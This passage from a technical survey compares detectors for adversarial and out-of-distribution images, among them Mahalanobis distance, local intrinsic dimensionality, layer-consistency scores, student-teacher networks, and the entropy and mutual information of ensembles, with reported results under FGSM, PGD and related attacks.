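The second point's combination of features is unusual, although neither feature is unusual by itself. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 57% of class A inputs have a distance above 1.1, and only 0.7% have one above 10.

The last column gives the probability of A if both classes are Gaussian and equally common. The abnormal point gets the more confident prediction because it is much further from B than from A. Under the Gaussian assumption, the probability of class c is proportional to exp(−Dc/2). Expanding Dc produces a term, f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x), that is the same for every class. The Mahalanobis distance includes this term, but a softmax does not, because the term cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The remaining terms are linear in the features,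 which gives the form of an ordinary classifier's last layer followed by a softmax.

This equivalence does not prove that a real network's features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues supported that assumption by showing that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's softmax.

They added two refinements. One changes each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, which makes normal and abnormal inputs easier to separate. The other computes the distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum. They tested both on a CIFAR-10 network that received house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs. At a false positive rate of 5%, the softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain distance detected 55%. Either refinement alone raised the distance's detection rate to more than 91%, and both together raised it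 to 96%.

### Intrinsic dimensionality and nearest neighbours

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, study the shape of an input's neighbourhood using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates the number of directions in which data spread out around a point. Doubling the radius around a point captures about four times as many neighbours on a flat surface and about eight times as many in a solid volume. With more dimensions, a larger share of neighbours lies near the outer edge.

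The detector finds the distances r₁ to rₖ from the input to its k nearest neighbours in a sample of normal data, and computes

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

The LID estimate is 1.7 if the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 10.5 if they are at 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. The formula uses only ratios of distances, so doubling every distance leaves the estimate unchanged. LID can therefore be high for an input that is not especially far from its neighbours.

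LID detection assumes a version of the off-manifold hypothesis, in which an attack pushes an image into a region that spans many more dimensions. The detector computes LID at several layers and combines the values with a simple regression model trained on normal and attacked images.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID was ineffective against transfer attacks, which is a serious weakness because these attacks need no access to the target network.

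Other detectors compare the neighbours' labels with the prediction. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, by Papernot and McDaniel, finds the most similar training images at each layer and counts how many belong to the predicted class. If the network classifies an image as a cat but most of its neighbours at the earlier layers are dogs, the prediction has little support.

The survey by Bulusu and colleagues describes a related trust score, which divides an input's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class, after removing outliers from the training data. An image at distance 6 from its predicted class and 3 from the nearest other class scores 0.5, so the prediction is suspicious. The trust score identified misclassified inputs well in low- and medium-dimensional data, but in high-dimensional data it did no better than the classifier's own confidence.

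Neighbour methods also must store their reference data. *A Few Large Shifts* calculates that 40,000 reference images with 1,024 features each require 41 million numbers, almost 24 times the number of parameters in ResNet-110, the CIFAR-10 network in its main tests. For ten classes and 512 features, a Mahalanobis detector needs only about 267,000 numbers per layer, nearly all of them in the covariance matrix.

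### Consistency between layers

The scores described so far compare an input with stored data or a summary of that data. Consistency scores measure whether the network's responses to an input are related to each other as they are for normal inputs.

*A Few Large Shifts* bases two such scores on the hypothesis that attacks cause unusually large amplification at a few transitions between a network's layers, while harmless changes do not. If dₖ is the mean squared difference between the features of a clean image and its altered version at layer k, the amplification from that layer to the next is roughly dₖ₊₁/dₖ. For example, differences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5 at three consecutive layers give amplifications of 2 and 25.

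To test it, the researchers measured the amplification at each transition under random cropping, mirroring and noise, and set the normal bound at the mean plus three standard deviations. They then applied FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack to 12 combinations of dataset and network. At least one transition exceeded its bound in 87.5% of attacked pairs, against 3.6% of benign pairs. In attacked pairs, the largest amplification made up 70% of the total on average.

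This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it does not measure how well a detector performs, because it requires the clean original. The benign pairs came from the same three transformations that set the bounds, so other harmless changes could exceed the bounds more often. The largest jump was most often between the last features and the logits on CIFAR-10, and between two late blocks on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it was between late blocks in one family of networks and at the first block in another.

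Recovery Testing replaces the missing original with a prediction of what each layer should contain. It works in four steps:

1. Using normal images only, the designer trains a small network for each chosen layer. It learns to reconstruct that layer's features from the features of the last hidden layer.
2. For a new image, the detector computes the squared reconstruction error at each of these layers.
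3. It applies a softmax to the errors and subtracts the entropy of the result from its maximum. This measures concentration, which is zero when all layers have equal errors and highest when one layer has nearly all the error.
4. It multiplies the concentration by the logarithm of the average error.

With three layers, errors of 3, 3 and 3 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1 and 7, which have the same average, give 1.17. The reasoning is that an attack often leaves the early features close to those of the original image and changes the later ones sharply. The reconstruction networks were trained only on early and late features that belong together, so they reconstruct the wrong early features. In practice, the size of the errors matters more than their concentration. Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, removing the size term lowered the AUC by 0.10, while removing the concentration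 term lowered it by 0.01.

Recovery Testing can't check the logits, because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. Logit-layer Testing checks whether the prediction is stable instead. The designer learns a few image transformations on normal data, starting from ones that leave the image unchanged. Training favours transformations that change the intermediate features but preserve the prediction. For a new image, the detector then:

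1. applies each transformation and measures the average squared change in the intermediate features, Δz;
2. measures the squared distance, Δℓ, between the transformed image's class probabilities and a prediction that gives the original label a probability of 1;
3. multiplies Δℓ by the entropy H of the original prediction, divides by Δz, and takes the logarithm;
4. averages the results over the transformations.

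With H = 0.5 and Δz = 2, a stable prediction with Δℓ = 0.02 scores −5.3, and an unstable one with Δℓ = 0.6 scores −1.9. Whenever a transformation changes the label, Δℓ is at least 0.5.

The entropy term makes this a mixture of an anomaly score and an uncertainty score, and detection depends heavily on that term. Without it, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.59 for PGD and from nearly 1 to 0.57 for AutoAttack. The paper also combines the two layer scores into one.

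Attacked images can be more stable under noise than clean ones. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) add random noise to an image and measure the change in its logits and in its attribution map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. They argue that noise changes the logits more for attacked images than for clean ones when the images are simple, such as handwritten digits. They argue the opposite for complex photographs, because clean photographs lie near class boundaries, where noise easily changes the prediction, while attacked ones lie in a sparse region where a little more noise has less effect. If so, a detector that treats instability as a sign of attack would have its threshold in the wrong direction for these photographs.

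### Students that imitate a teacher

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts a method that manufacturers use to find defective products. The teacher is a fixed network with the same weights as the classifier under attack. Ten smaller networks, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's features on clean images. Each student processes only part of the image at a time, such as a patch of 17 by 17 pixels on CIFAR-10.

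At each position in a new image, the detector computes the imitation error e, which is the average squared distance between the students' features and the teacher's, and the variance v among the students. The detector standardizes e and v by subtracting their means on clean images and dividing by their standard deviations, then adds the two results. The anomaly score is the average of this sum over all positions, and it is close to 0 for a typical clean image.

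The imitation error includes the variance, because it equals the variance of the students' outputs plus the squared distance between their average and the teacher's output. If the teacher outputs 5 and two students output 2 and 4, their squared errors are 9 and 1, so the imitation error is 5. The students' average is 3, so the squared distance is 4 and the variance is 1.

Disagreement among student networks trained to imitate a teacher's features can serve as an anomaly score. Because the students predict features rather than class probabilities, a confident classification does not limit their disagreement as it does in a classifier ensemble. The teacher also provides a fixed reference, so if an attack makes all the students give the same wrong output, their variance is zero but the imitation error remains.

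The method fails if the students learn to imitate the teacher on abnormal inputs too, so Rojas gave them a different architecture from the teacher's. Rojas trained the students only on clean images but used FGSM images to choose which version of their weights to keep. Rojas describes this step as useful but not necessary.

The results depended strongly on the dataset. Rojas measured the area under the detection curve only for false positive rates up to 20%, so a perfect detector scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02. Against PGD with a budget of 8/255:

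| Dataset | LID | Mahalanobis | Student-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.137 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.067 | 0.157 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.087 |
| ImageNet | 0.054 | 0.154 | 0.023 |

The students did best on simple images and barely better than guessing on ImageNet. Rojas suggests that the teacher's computation is harder for small networks to imitate when images vary more. This is plausible, since an attack is harder to detect when the students already make large errors on clean images, but Rojas did not test larger students. In the same tests, attackers who knew the detector evaded all of these methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

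### Choosing layers and tuning weights

All these scores depend on which layers supply the features, and the best layer varies with the input. Feinman and colleagues used the last hidden layer, but Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier layers often worked better for detecting DeepFool images and some out-of-distribution images. *A Few Large Shifts* can start each of its two scores at a different layer. Using the same starting layer for both lowered the AUC by about 0.01 on average, and by up to 0.036 for PGD.

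Combining layers avoids having to choose one, but someone must then set the weights. Lee and colleagues fitted them on normal and attacked images, as the LID detector does. A Mahalanobis distance from a single layer needs no attack examples, whereas the weighted version does. To find out how much this matters, they fitted three detectors on FGSM images and tested them on other attacks. Each row below shows the largest drop for one detector across their six combinations of network and dataset:

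| Detector | Attack and dataset | AUC when fitted on the same attack | AUC when fitted on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density plus model confidence | BIM, CIFAR-10 | 0.968 | 0.031 |
| LID | BIM, CIFAR-100 | 0.969 | 0.558 |
| Mahalanobis | DeepFool, SVHN | 0.957 | 0.722 |

These are worst cases, and the Mahalanobis detector usually lost much less. But the first detector, with an AUC of 0.031, rated nearly every attacked image as more normal than a clean one, because the weights from FGSM counted evidence of an attack as evidence of a clean image.

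Tuning on attacks can also weaken the detection of other abnormal inputs. When Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector of a CIFAR-100 network on images of house numbers, it caught 92% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 42% when they tuned it on FGSM images.

### Harmless changes that look abnormal

A dirty camera lens or a compressed image file can also raise an anomaly score. *A Few Large Shifts* measured the problem for its two scores combined. The researchers set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, changed the images in harmless ways, and then set a new threshold for each kind of change:

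| Change | False positive rate, original threshold | False positive rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Blur and new lighting hardly affected the detector, but noise and pixelation made it nearly useless until the researchers adjusted the threshold. The strength of the change also matters. Random noise of up to 8/255 that left the predictions unchanged did not raise the false positive rate, but noise of up to 32/255 raised it to 17.5%.

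To adjust the threshold, the operator has to know that conditions have changed and needs normal images from the new conditions. Raising the threshold also lets more attacks through.

The normal data must also cover the variation that will occur in use. A related test compared each altered image with its original. When the researchers set the threshold using only noisy images, the detector flagged 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. When they used noisy, cropped and mirrored images, it flagged between 4% and 6% of each kind.

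## When the signals contradict one another

Two uncertainty scores can put the same pair of images in opposite order. Suppose that two models each classify images as cat or dog. On an unaltered but ambiguous image, both give "cat" a probability of 0.50. On an attacked image, one gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.60. In bits, the scores are:

| Image | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
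|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, unaltered | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Attacked | 0.732 | 0.526 | 0.206 |

The ambiguous image is more suspicious than the attacked one when ranked by predictive entropy, but less suspicious when ranked by mutual information. Both calculations are correct. The attacked image has 0.206 bits more mutual information than the ambiguous image but 0.474 bits less expected entropy, so its predictive entropy is 0.268 bits lower.

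The conflict depends on the clean image as much as on the attack. If both models gave "cat" a probability of 0.99 on a clean image, its entropy would be 0.08 and its mutual information 0, and the attacked image would look more suspicious on both scores. Conflicts therefore become more common as the share of ambiguous images in the normal data grows.

### Ambiguous digits

Smith and Gal found the same conflict in a trained network when they blended 3,000 random pairs of test digits from different classes, halfway between the two digits. Entropy was high both for plausible blends and for those that looked like two overlaid digits, and only mutual information separated the two kinds.

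Their two-dimensional map of digit images also shows a case where entropy gives the better warning. Close to the real digits, mutual information was low everywhere, and entropy was high in the strips between classes, where the images are ambiguous. Far from any digit, large regions also had high entropy and low mutual information. A detector based on disagreement would accept those images as merely ambiguous, although they resemble nothing in the training data.

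In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) compared entropy with an anomaly score based on the density of training data around an image's features. They trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits mixed with deliberately ambiguous ones, and used Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of a single network was high for ambiguous digits and low for clear ones, but it could take any value for clothing. Networks trained on the same data could even give very different entropies for the same unfamiliar image. The anomaly score separated clothing from digits but did not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones.

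This worked only with a suitable network. The researchers used spectral normalisation, a training technique that limits how strongly each layer can amplify differences between inputs, in a network whose layers also pass their inputs forward unchanged. In two older designs without these, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped. The researchers attribute the overlap to feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar images to the same features as familiar ones, so no score computed from those features can separate the two.

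Such conflicts are hard to see on common benchmarks because these contain few ambiguous images. In the same paper, a five-network ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 detected images of house numbers with an AUC of 0.977 using predictive entropy and 0.972 using mutual information. A designer who tested only on this pair of datasets would conclude that the choice of score hardly matters.

### Cats against dogs

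Smith and Gal then tested the scores on attacks against a classifier of cat and dog photographs. They started with a ResNet, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and trained it to tell cats from dogs.

The attacks were BIM, MIM and FGM, with L∞ budgets of 5 and 10. The normal inputs included ordinary test photographs and copies with random noise, so a detector that reacted to any change in the pixels would do badly. The researchers computed the entropy with dropout switched off, the predictive entropy with dropout on, and the mutual information with dropout on. Without dropout every pass gives the same prediction, so mutual information is always zero. The first three columns of numbers are AUCs, and the last is the share of attacked images whose label changed with dropout on:

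| Attack and budget | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| BIM, 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 92% |
| MIM, 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |
| MIM, 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 91% |
| FGM, 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| FGM, 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 55% |

For BIM with a budget of 5, a random attacked image had higher entropy than a random normal one only 7% of the time, but higher mutual information 73% of the time. Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information was useful, which is true for a detector that flags high scores. But a detector that flagged low entropy would have had an AUC of 0.93 against the same attack and 0.95 against MIM. Entropy therefore separated the iterative attacks from normal images better than mutual information did, but the attacked images tended to have lower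 entropy rather than higher.

However, the reversed rule would miss attacks that stop near a boundary. The advantage of mutual information in this experiment was that it ranked most pairs correctly without any knowledge of the attack, although its AUC of 0.73 means it put more than a quarter of them in the wrong order.

Neither score detected FGM, the single-step attack. When the researchers removed the attacked images whose label had not changed, the AUC of mutual information fell to 0.50 for the smaller budget and 0.49 for the larger one. They suspected this was linked to the attack's low success rate but did not investigate.

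Two features of this experiment probably made the entropy result more extreme than it would be elsewhere. With only two classes, a successful attack that continues past the decision boundary must lower the entropy. The normal images also seem to have had high entropy. Smith and Gal infer that many of them were ambiguous to the model, and note that it was less accurate with dropout than without it, possibly because the dropout rate was high. This would explain why the AUC of entropy was 0.32 without dropout and 0.07 with it.

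### Less entropy but more disagreement

The attacked photographs tended to have lower predictive entropy and higher mutual information than normal ones. This is consistent with the rule that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because the rule applies to the two scores of a single image, whereas an AUC compares one score across many images. In the two-model example, the normal image has mutual information of 0 and entropy of 1.000, and the attacked image has mutual information of 0.206 and entropy of 0.732. Mutual information is below entropy for both images, but the AUC is 0 for entropy and 1 for mutual information.

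The limit matters once an attack makes the average prediction nearly certain. At a probability of 0.99 for the wrong class, neither score can exceed 0.08 bits. A normal image for which the two models gave "cat" 0.70 and 0.30 would have mutual information of 0.12 bits. Both scores would make the normal image look more suspicious than the attacked one. BIM and MIM must have left many photographs with enough entropy for the dropout passes to disagree noticeably.

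### Attacks that raised the entropy

Strong attacks can raise predictive entropy instead of lowering it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) tested speech recognition models on 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 altered with PGD. All the models were more uncertain about the altered inputs, and entropy showed the difference most clearly.

*Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification* (2020) applied PGD to handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Entropy gave higher AUCs than the variance of the predictions, which approximates mutual information. The scores were weak on clothing, where one of the two models tested was only slightly better than guessing and the other was worse.

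The results may differ from those on the cat and dog photographs partly because the attacks had different targets. Smith and Gal attacked the dropout network and then measured its average prediction. In the study of digits and clothing, PGD computed its gradient from a single random sample of the network. Making one sample confident does not necessarily make the others confident, so their average prediction can become more spread out. Schweighofer and colleagues saw this when they attacked one member of an ensemble with PGD. The attack lowered that network's entropy but slightly raised the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction.

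### Five kinds of input

The table below compares the scores for five kinds of input. "Measured" means researchers observed the result in at least one experiment, and "expected" means it follows from how the score works.

| Input | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, unaltered image | High (measured) | Low (measured) | Normal (measured) |
| Attack that stops at a boundary | High (expected) | Raised if the models' boundaries differ (expected) | Raised (measured) |
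| Attack that makes the model confident | Usually low for the attacked model (measured) | Somewhat raised (measured), but low if the average prediction is nearly certain (expected) | Raised (measured) |
| Meaningless image classified with confidence | Low (measured) | Low in some regions for dropout (measured) | High unless features collapse (expected) |
| Harmless change, such as noise or blur | Raised (measured) | Raised (measured) | Raised or normal, depending on the change (measured) |

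The row for boundary attacks is the least certain. Predictive entropy must be elevated, because two classes are about equally probable, but mutual information depends on how the ensemble members produce that average. Separately trained networks have slightly different decision boundaries, so some members may assign high probability to one class and some to the other, which makes mutual information high. If every member instead splits its probability evenly, mutual information is low, and both uncertainty scores are the same as for an ambiguous clean image. An anomaly score could still tell the two images apart, since Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector worked well against DeepFool when tuned on that attack.

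Several detectors, including kernel density, produced the anomaly result for attacks that continue past the decision boundary. The meaningless images in the fourth row are dangerous because, in the holes that Smith and Gal found, a dropout detector can fail on both uncertainty scores at once.

Some of the evidence on harmless changes comes from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as noise and blur at five levels of severity. Schweighofer and colleagues measured how well each score from a ten-network ensemble separated corrupted images from clean ones, averaged over 15 corruptions. Disagreement scores separated them better than entropy at intermediate severities and equally well at the highest severity. This sensitivity is a drawback in an attack detector because it causes false alarms on moderately degraded images.

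Corruption can make a model less accurate even when nobody intended an attack. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) report in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the second of five levels of corruption lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 27%. Rejecting such an image counts as a false positive for an attack detector, but it may still prevent a wrong prediction.

### How closely the scores agree

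A rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree in the order they give a set of inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues used Kendall's version. Apart from an adjustment for ties, it is the share of image pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.8, the two scores put 90% of pairs in the same order.

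Correlations between the scores were computed for ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, first on CIFAR-10 test images and then on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. On the CIFAR-10 images, the scores fell into groups whose members were highly correlated. Predictive entropy and expected entropy belonged to one group, while the entropy of a single network ranked images differently. Mutual information belonged to another group, with two related measures of disagreement. One of these, the average divergence between pairs of ensemble members, equals the sum of the other two measures in the group, so some of the agreement within the group follows from how the measures are defined.

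On the unfamiliar photographs, the correlations were very low overall, and the strongest that remained were among the disagreement measures. Dropout samples gave a similar result on unfamiliar images, but on familiar images the entropies also correlated strongly with the disagreement measures.

With a third method, the Laplace approximation, the entropy scores instead stayed highly correlated, even on LSUN. This method samples weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones, and here it sampled only those of the last layer. The researchers suggest that the sampled networks did not disagree much with the original one on LSUN.

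Given these results, it is unsafe to drop a score just because it looks redundant on normal data. Two scores that rank familiar images almost identically may rank unfamiliar ones differently, and a detector is meant to find unfamiliar inputs, among others. However, the experiment did not measure correlations on attacked images, and an attack that makes a whole ensemble confident should lower both entropy and disagreement.

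### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

Researchers dispute whether any method can make expected entropy measure only ambiguity in the data and mutual information measure only the model's lack of knowledge. If a method did, a conflict between entropy and disagreement would be easy to interpret.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested the standard decomposition with twelve methods of producing several predictions, including dropout, deep ensembles and evidential networks. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. They concluded that the two estimates capture the same thing in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites these and similar results to argue that the two uncertainties cannot be split exactly.

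Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data and so less familiar to the model. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used images that several people had labelled and treated the entropy of those labels as the true ambiguity. Its correlation with the models' epistemic uncertainty was at most 0.45, well below 0.78. This estimate may be too low because it measures epistemic uncertainty with a second decomposition formula, and errors in that measurement would weaken the correlation.

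Two separate methods, the Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary single network, were much less correlated, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted ImageNet images and was almost unrelated to human disagreement about labels. But it was the only method tuned on the corruptions in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level more severe. A low correlation also doesn't by itself make a score useful, since a score made of random numbers would have one too.

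Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, use another formula. Each of their networks predicts a mean and a variance for every logit. The average of the variances is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict means of 2 and 4 for a logit, with variances of 1 and 3, the aleatoric part is 2 and the epistemic part is 1. The researchers then convert each part into class probabilities and compute their entropy. Unlike the variances, these entropies do not add up to the total uncertainty.

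Researchers trained networks to predict a curve whose noise grows steadily, then tested them beyond the range of the training data. The aleatoric estimate should have kept growing there, but it stayed constant for ensembles and for Flipout, a method that samples random weights. The researchers also trained classifiers on photographs of faces, each labelled with an emotion by ten people. The aleatoric estimates varied with the method, even though a face is equally ambiguous whichever method is used. Flipout gave almost no epistemic uncertainty even when its prediction was wrong. Ensembles separated the two uncertainties best overall, but the evidence from faces is thin because the researchers judged the results by eye on the five images that people disagreed about most.

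de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object to using correlation as the test. If ambiguous images in a dataset also tend to be unfamiliar, two accurate estimates must correlate. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and checking that only the matching estimate responds:

- Training on between 1% and 100% of the data changes the lack of knowledge but not the ambiguity, so only the epistemic estimate should change.
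- Giving between 0% and 100% of the training images random labels changes the ambiguity, so only the aleatoric estimate should change, except at extreme noise levels.

The true uncertainties are not observable, so the researchers used the resulting change in accuracy to track them. The formula based on logit variances failed this test because its epistemic estimate rose with label noise (correlation above 0.72). The standard decomposition did better. Its mutual information stayed fairly constant as labels became noisier, but its expected entropy responded to the amount of training data (correlation about 0.6). A deep ensemble trained on ImageNet also gave a sound epistemic estimate but a contaminated aleatoric one.

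The direction of that contamination varies. Expected entropy rose with the amount of data in de Jong and colleagues' experiments and fell in Wimmer and colleagues', although the ambiguity of the data did not change in either. De Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on smaller datasets to avoid underfitting, which may have made those networks overconfident.

Several differences in design help to explain why these studies disagree:

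- **Starting weights.** Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks on ImageNet, while de Jong and colleagues trained their ImageNet ensemble from scratch. Toure and Stephens report that the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty was 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Networks that start from the same weights may end up too similar to disagree in an informative way.
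- **Details of the sampling method.** Flipout was among the best methods for de Jong and colleagues, who used the standard decomposition and a prior, a starting assumption that keeps the sampled weights spread out. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori used logit variances and switched the prior off, which may have let the samples become nearly identical.
- **The test images.** Schweighofer and colleagues found low correlations on unfamiliar images, while the correlations of 0.78 and above come from ordinary test images. Mucsányi and colleagues did try adding more epistemic uncertainty to their data, and the correlations did not fall much.

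The size of the ensemble is a less likely explanation. Christensen and colleagues showed that small ensembles cannot produce every combination of the two uncertainties. For instance, if five models each choose between two classes with complete certainty, mutual information can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67 nats, depending on whether none, one or two of them disagree with the majority. Larger ensembles allow more values, which could help separate the uncertainties, but when they added members, they found no clear trend in how entangled the two estimates were, although both became better at detecting unfamiliar classes.

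The studies are therefore compatible with the view that mutual information from separately trained networks is a usable but imperfect sign that the model lacks knowledge, and that expected entropy is a poorer sign of ambiguity. This is because expected entropy also changes with the model's lack of knowledge and with how long the networks were trained.

### What a contradiction tells a defender

When entropy is high but disagreement is low, the models all divide their probability among the classes in much the same way. The input may be ambiguous and harmless, but it could also be an attack that pushed the input towards every model's decision boundary, or an unfamiliar image for which all the models give the same flat prediction. A normal anomaly score makes the harmless explanation more likely, provided that the network doesn't map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

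Entropy that is low relative to normal data, combined with relatively high disagreement, can come from the iterative attacks on cat and dog photographs or from a clean image that one ensemble member misclassifies. Low entropy with a high anomaly score can come from a high-confidence attack, a meaningless image, or a noisy photograph that the model classifies correctly. Neither pattern shows that someone altered the input on purpose or that the prediction is wrong.

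Like any alarm, a contradiction between signals is of limited use because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and a particular contradiction appears in 30% of attacked inputs and 1% of normal ones. Then only 0.3% of the inputs that show it are attacks. The contradiction may justify a closer look at an input, but it is far from enough to identify an attack.

The scores can also mislead when they agree. A dropout network can have low uncertainty on a meaningless image. If it also maps the image to features typical of its training data, the image's entropy, mutual information and anomaly score will all look normal.

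## Which signal detects which attack

A fair comparison of signals must use the same model and the same attacked inputs. Few studies do this, and most of those use gradient attacks on small images. Except where noted, the attacker in the tests below does not try to evade the detector.

Schweighofer and colleagues give the most direct comparison in the 2025 revision of their paper. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. They attacked a single network with FGSM and PGD, using an L∞ budget of 8/255. The normal inputs were test images that the network classified correctly, and the adversarial inputs were attacked versions that it misclassified. They ranked the uncertainty scores by their AUC on these images.

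This selection probably raises the AUC of every score. Networks tend to be less certain about images they misclassify, even without an attack, so a score that only detects errors will do well. A deployed detector also receives clean images that the model gets wrong, and some of these would cause false alarms. But the selection method was the same for both attacks, so comparing FGSM with PGD is still fair.

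### Single-step attacks

FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network's own prediction and, more clearly, the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The best detectors were predictive entropy, expected entropy and a total score that adds the average divergence between pairs of networks to the expected entropy. Mutual information and the other measures of disagreement did worse, which surprised the researchers.

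This is probably because FGSM takes one large step along a gradient that is accurate only near the original image. The step often moves the image out of the region where the network is confident, but not far into the region of another class. If the other networks respond similarly, they all become less certain without disagreeing much.

Older evidence is less favourable. In Smith and Gal's test, neither entropy nor mutual information detected FGM attacks much better than guessing. Smith and Gal also counted failed attacks and used noisy photographs as normal inputs, which made the test harder but closer to what a deployed detector would face.

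Schweighofer and colleagues did not include anomaly scores in the comparison. Other work suggests that how well these scores detect single-step attacks depends on the data. Bhusal and colleagues applied FGSM, a single-step attack, with a budget of 8/255 to 10,000 images from each of two datasets. They mapped the features of the last hidden layer onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together. Most attacked CIFAR-10 images lay outside the clean data, while attacked handwritten digits lay among the clean ones. This is weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances, so points that overlap on the plane may be far apart in the full feature space.

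### Iterative attacks

The ranking reversed under PGD at the same budget. Measures of disagreement detected the attack best, and the attacked network's own entropy did worse than guessing because the attack had lowered it. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction rose slightly.

An example with five networks and two classes shows how this can happen. The attacker targets one network, and all three images originally show a dog:

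| Image | "Dog" from the attacked network | "Dog" from the other four | Attacked network's entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but difficult | 0.65 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.020 |
| After FGSM | 0.40 | 0.60 each | 0.673 | 0.686 | 0.013 |
| After PGD | 0.001 | 0.90 each | 0.008 | 0.593 | 0.331 |

Predictive entropy ranks the FGSM image above the clean one and the PGD image below it. Mutual information reverses this order. All five networks give similarly uncertain predictions on the FGSM image, so their predictions differ little and mutual information is low. PGD changes the image in steps that raise the probability of the wrong class, until the attacked network gives that class almost all the probability. These steps are tailored to that network's weights and affect the other networks less, so the predictions differ more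 and mutual information is high.

The disagreement therefore depends on the attack not transferring fully to the other networks. Schweighofer and colleagues expect similar results if the attacker targets the ensemble's average prediction, because adversarial inputs transfer well between similar networks. Their measurements give some reason to doubt this. PGD lowered the attacked network's entropy but not the ensemble's, so it must have affected the other networks less. An attack on the average prediction would probably lower its entropy too, as it did in Smith and Gal's experiment, where mutual information still had an AUC of about 0.7.

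Schweighofer and colleagues also tried treating low uncertainty as the sign of an attack, and the attacked network's own entropy then became the best score. They do not recommend this as a defence, because it relies on knowing that the attack made that particular network overconfident. An attacker could also limit how far the entropy moves from its original value.

### How detection changes with the size of the attack

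A single budget can hide a large part of the picture. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four kinds of network that predict a Dirichlet distribution, at six attack sizes. Two of the four were a prior network and an evidential network. The others were:

- **DDNet**, which learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from an ensemble.
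- **PostNet**, which estimates how densely training data surround an input's features and lowers its evidence where data are sparse.

The main score was differential entropy, the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution itself. It measures how widely the possible predictions spread, and it can be negative. With two classes, it is 0 for the flat distribution with parameters (1, 1), about −1.6 for (50, 50) and about −3.6 for (100, 1). An attack that creates a lot of evidence for one wrong class therefore lowers this entropy.

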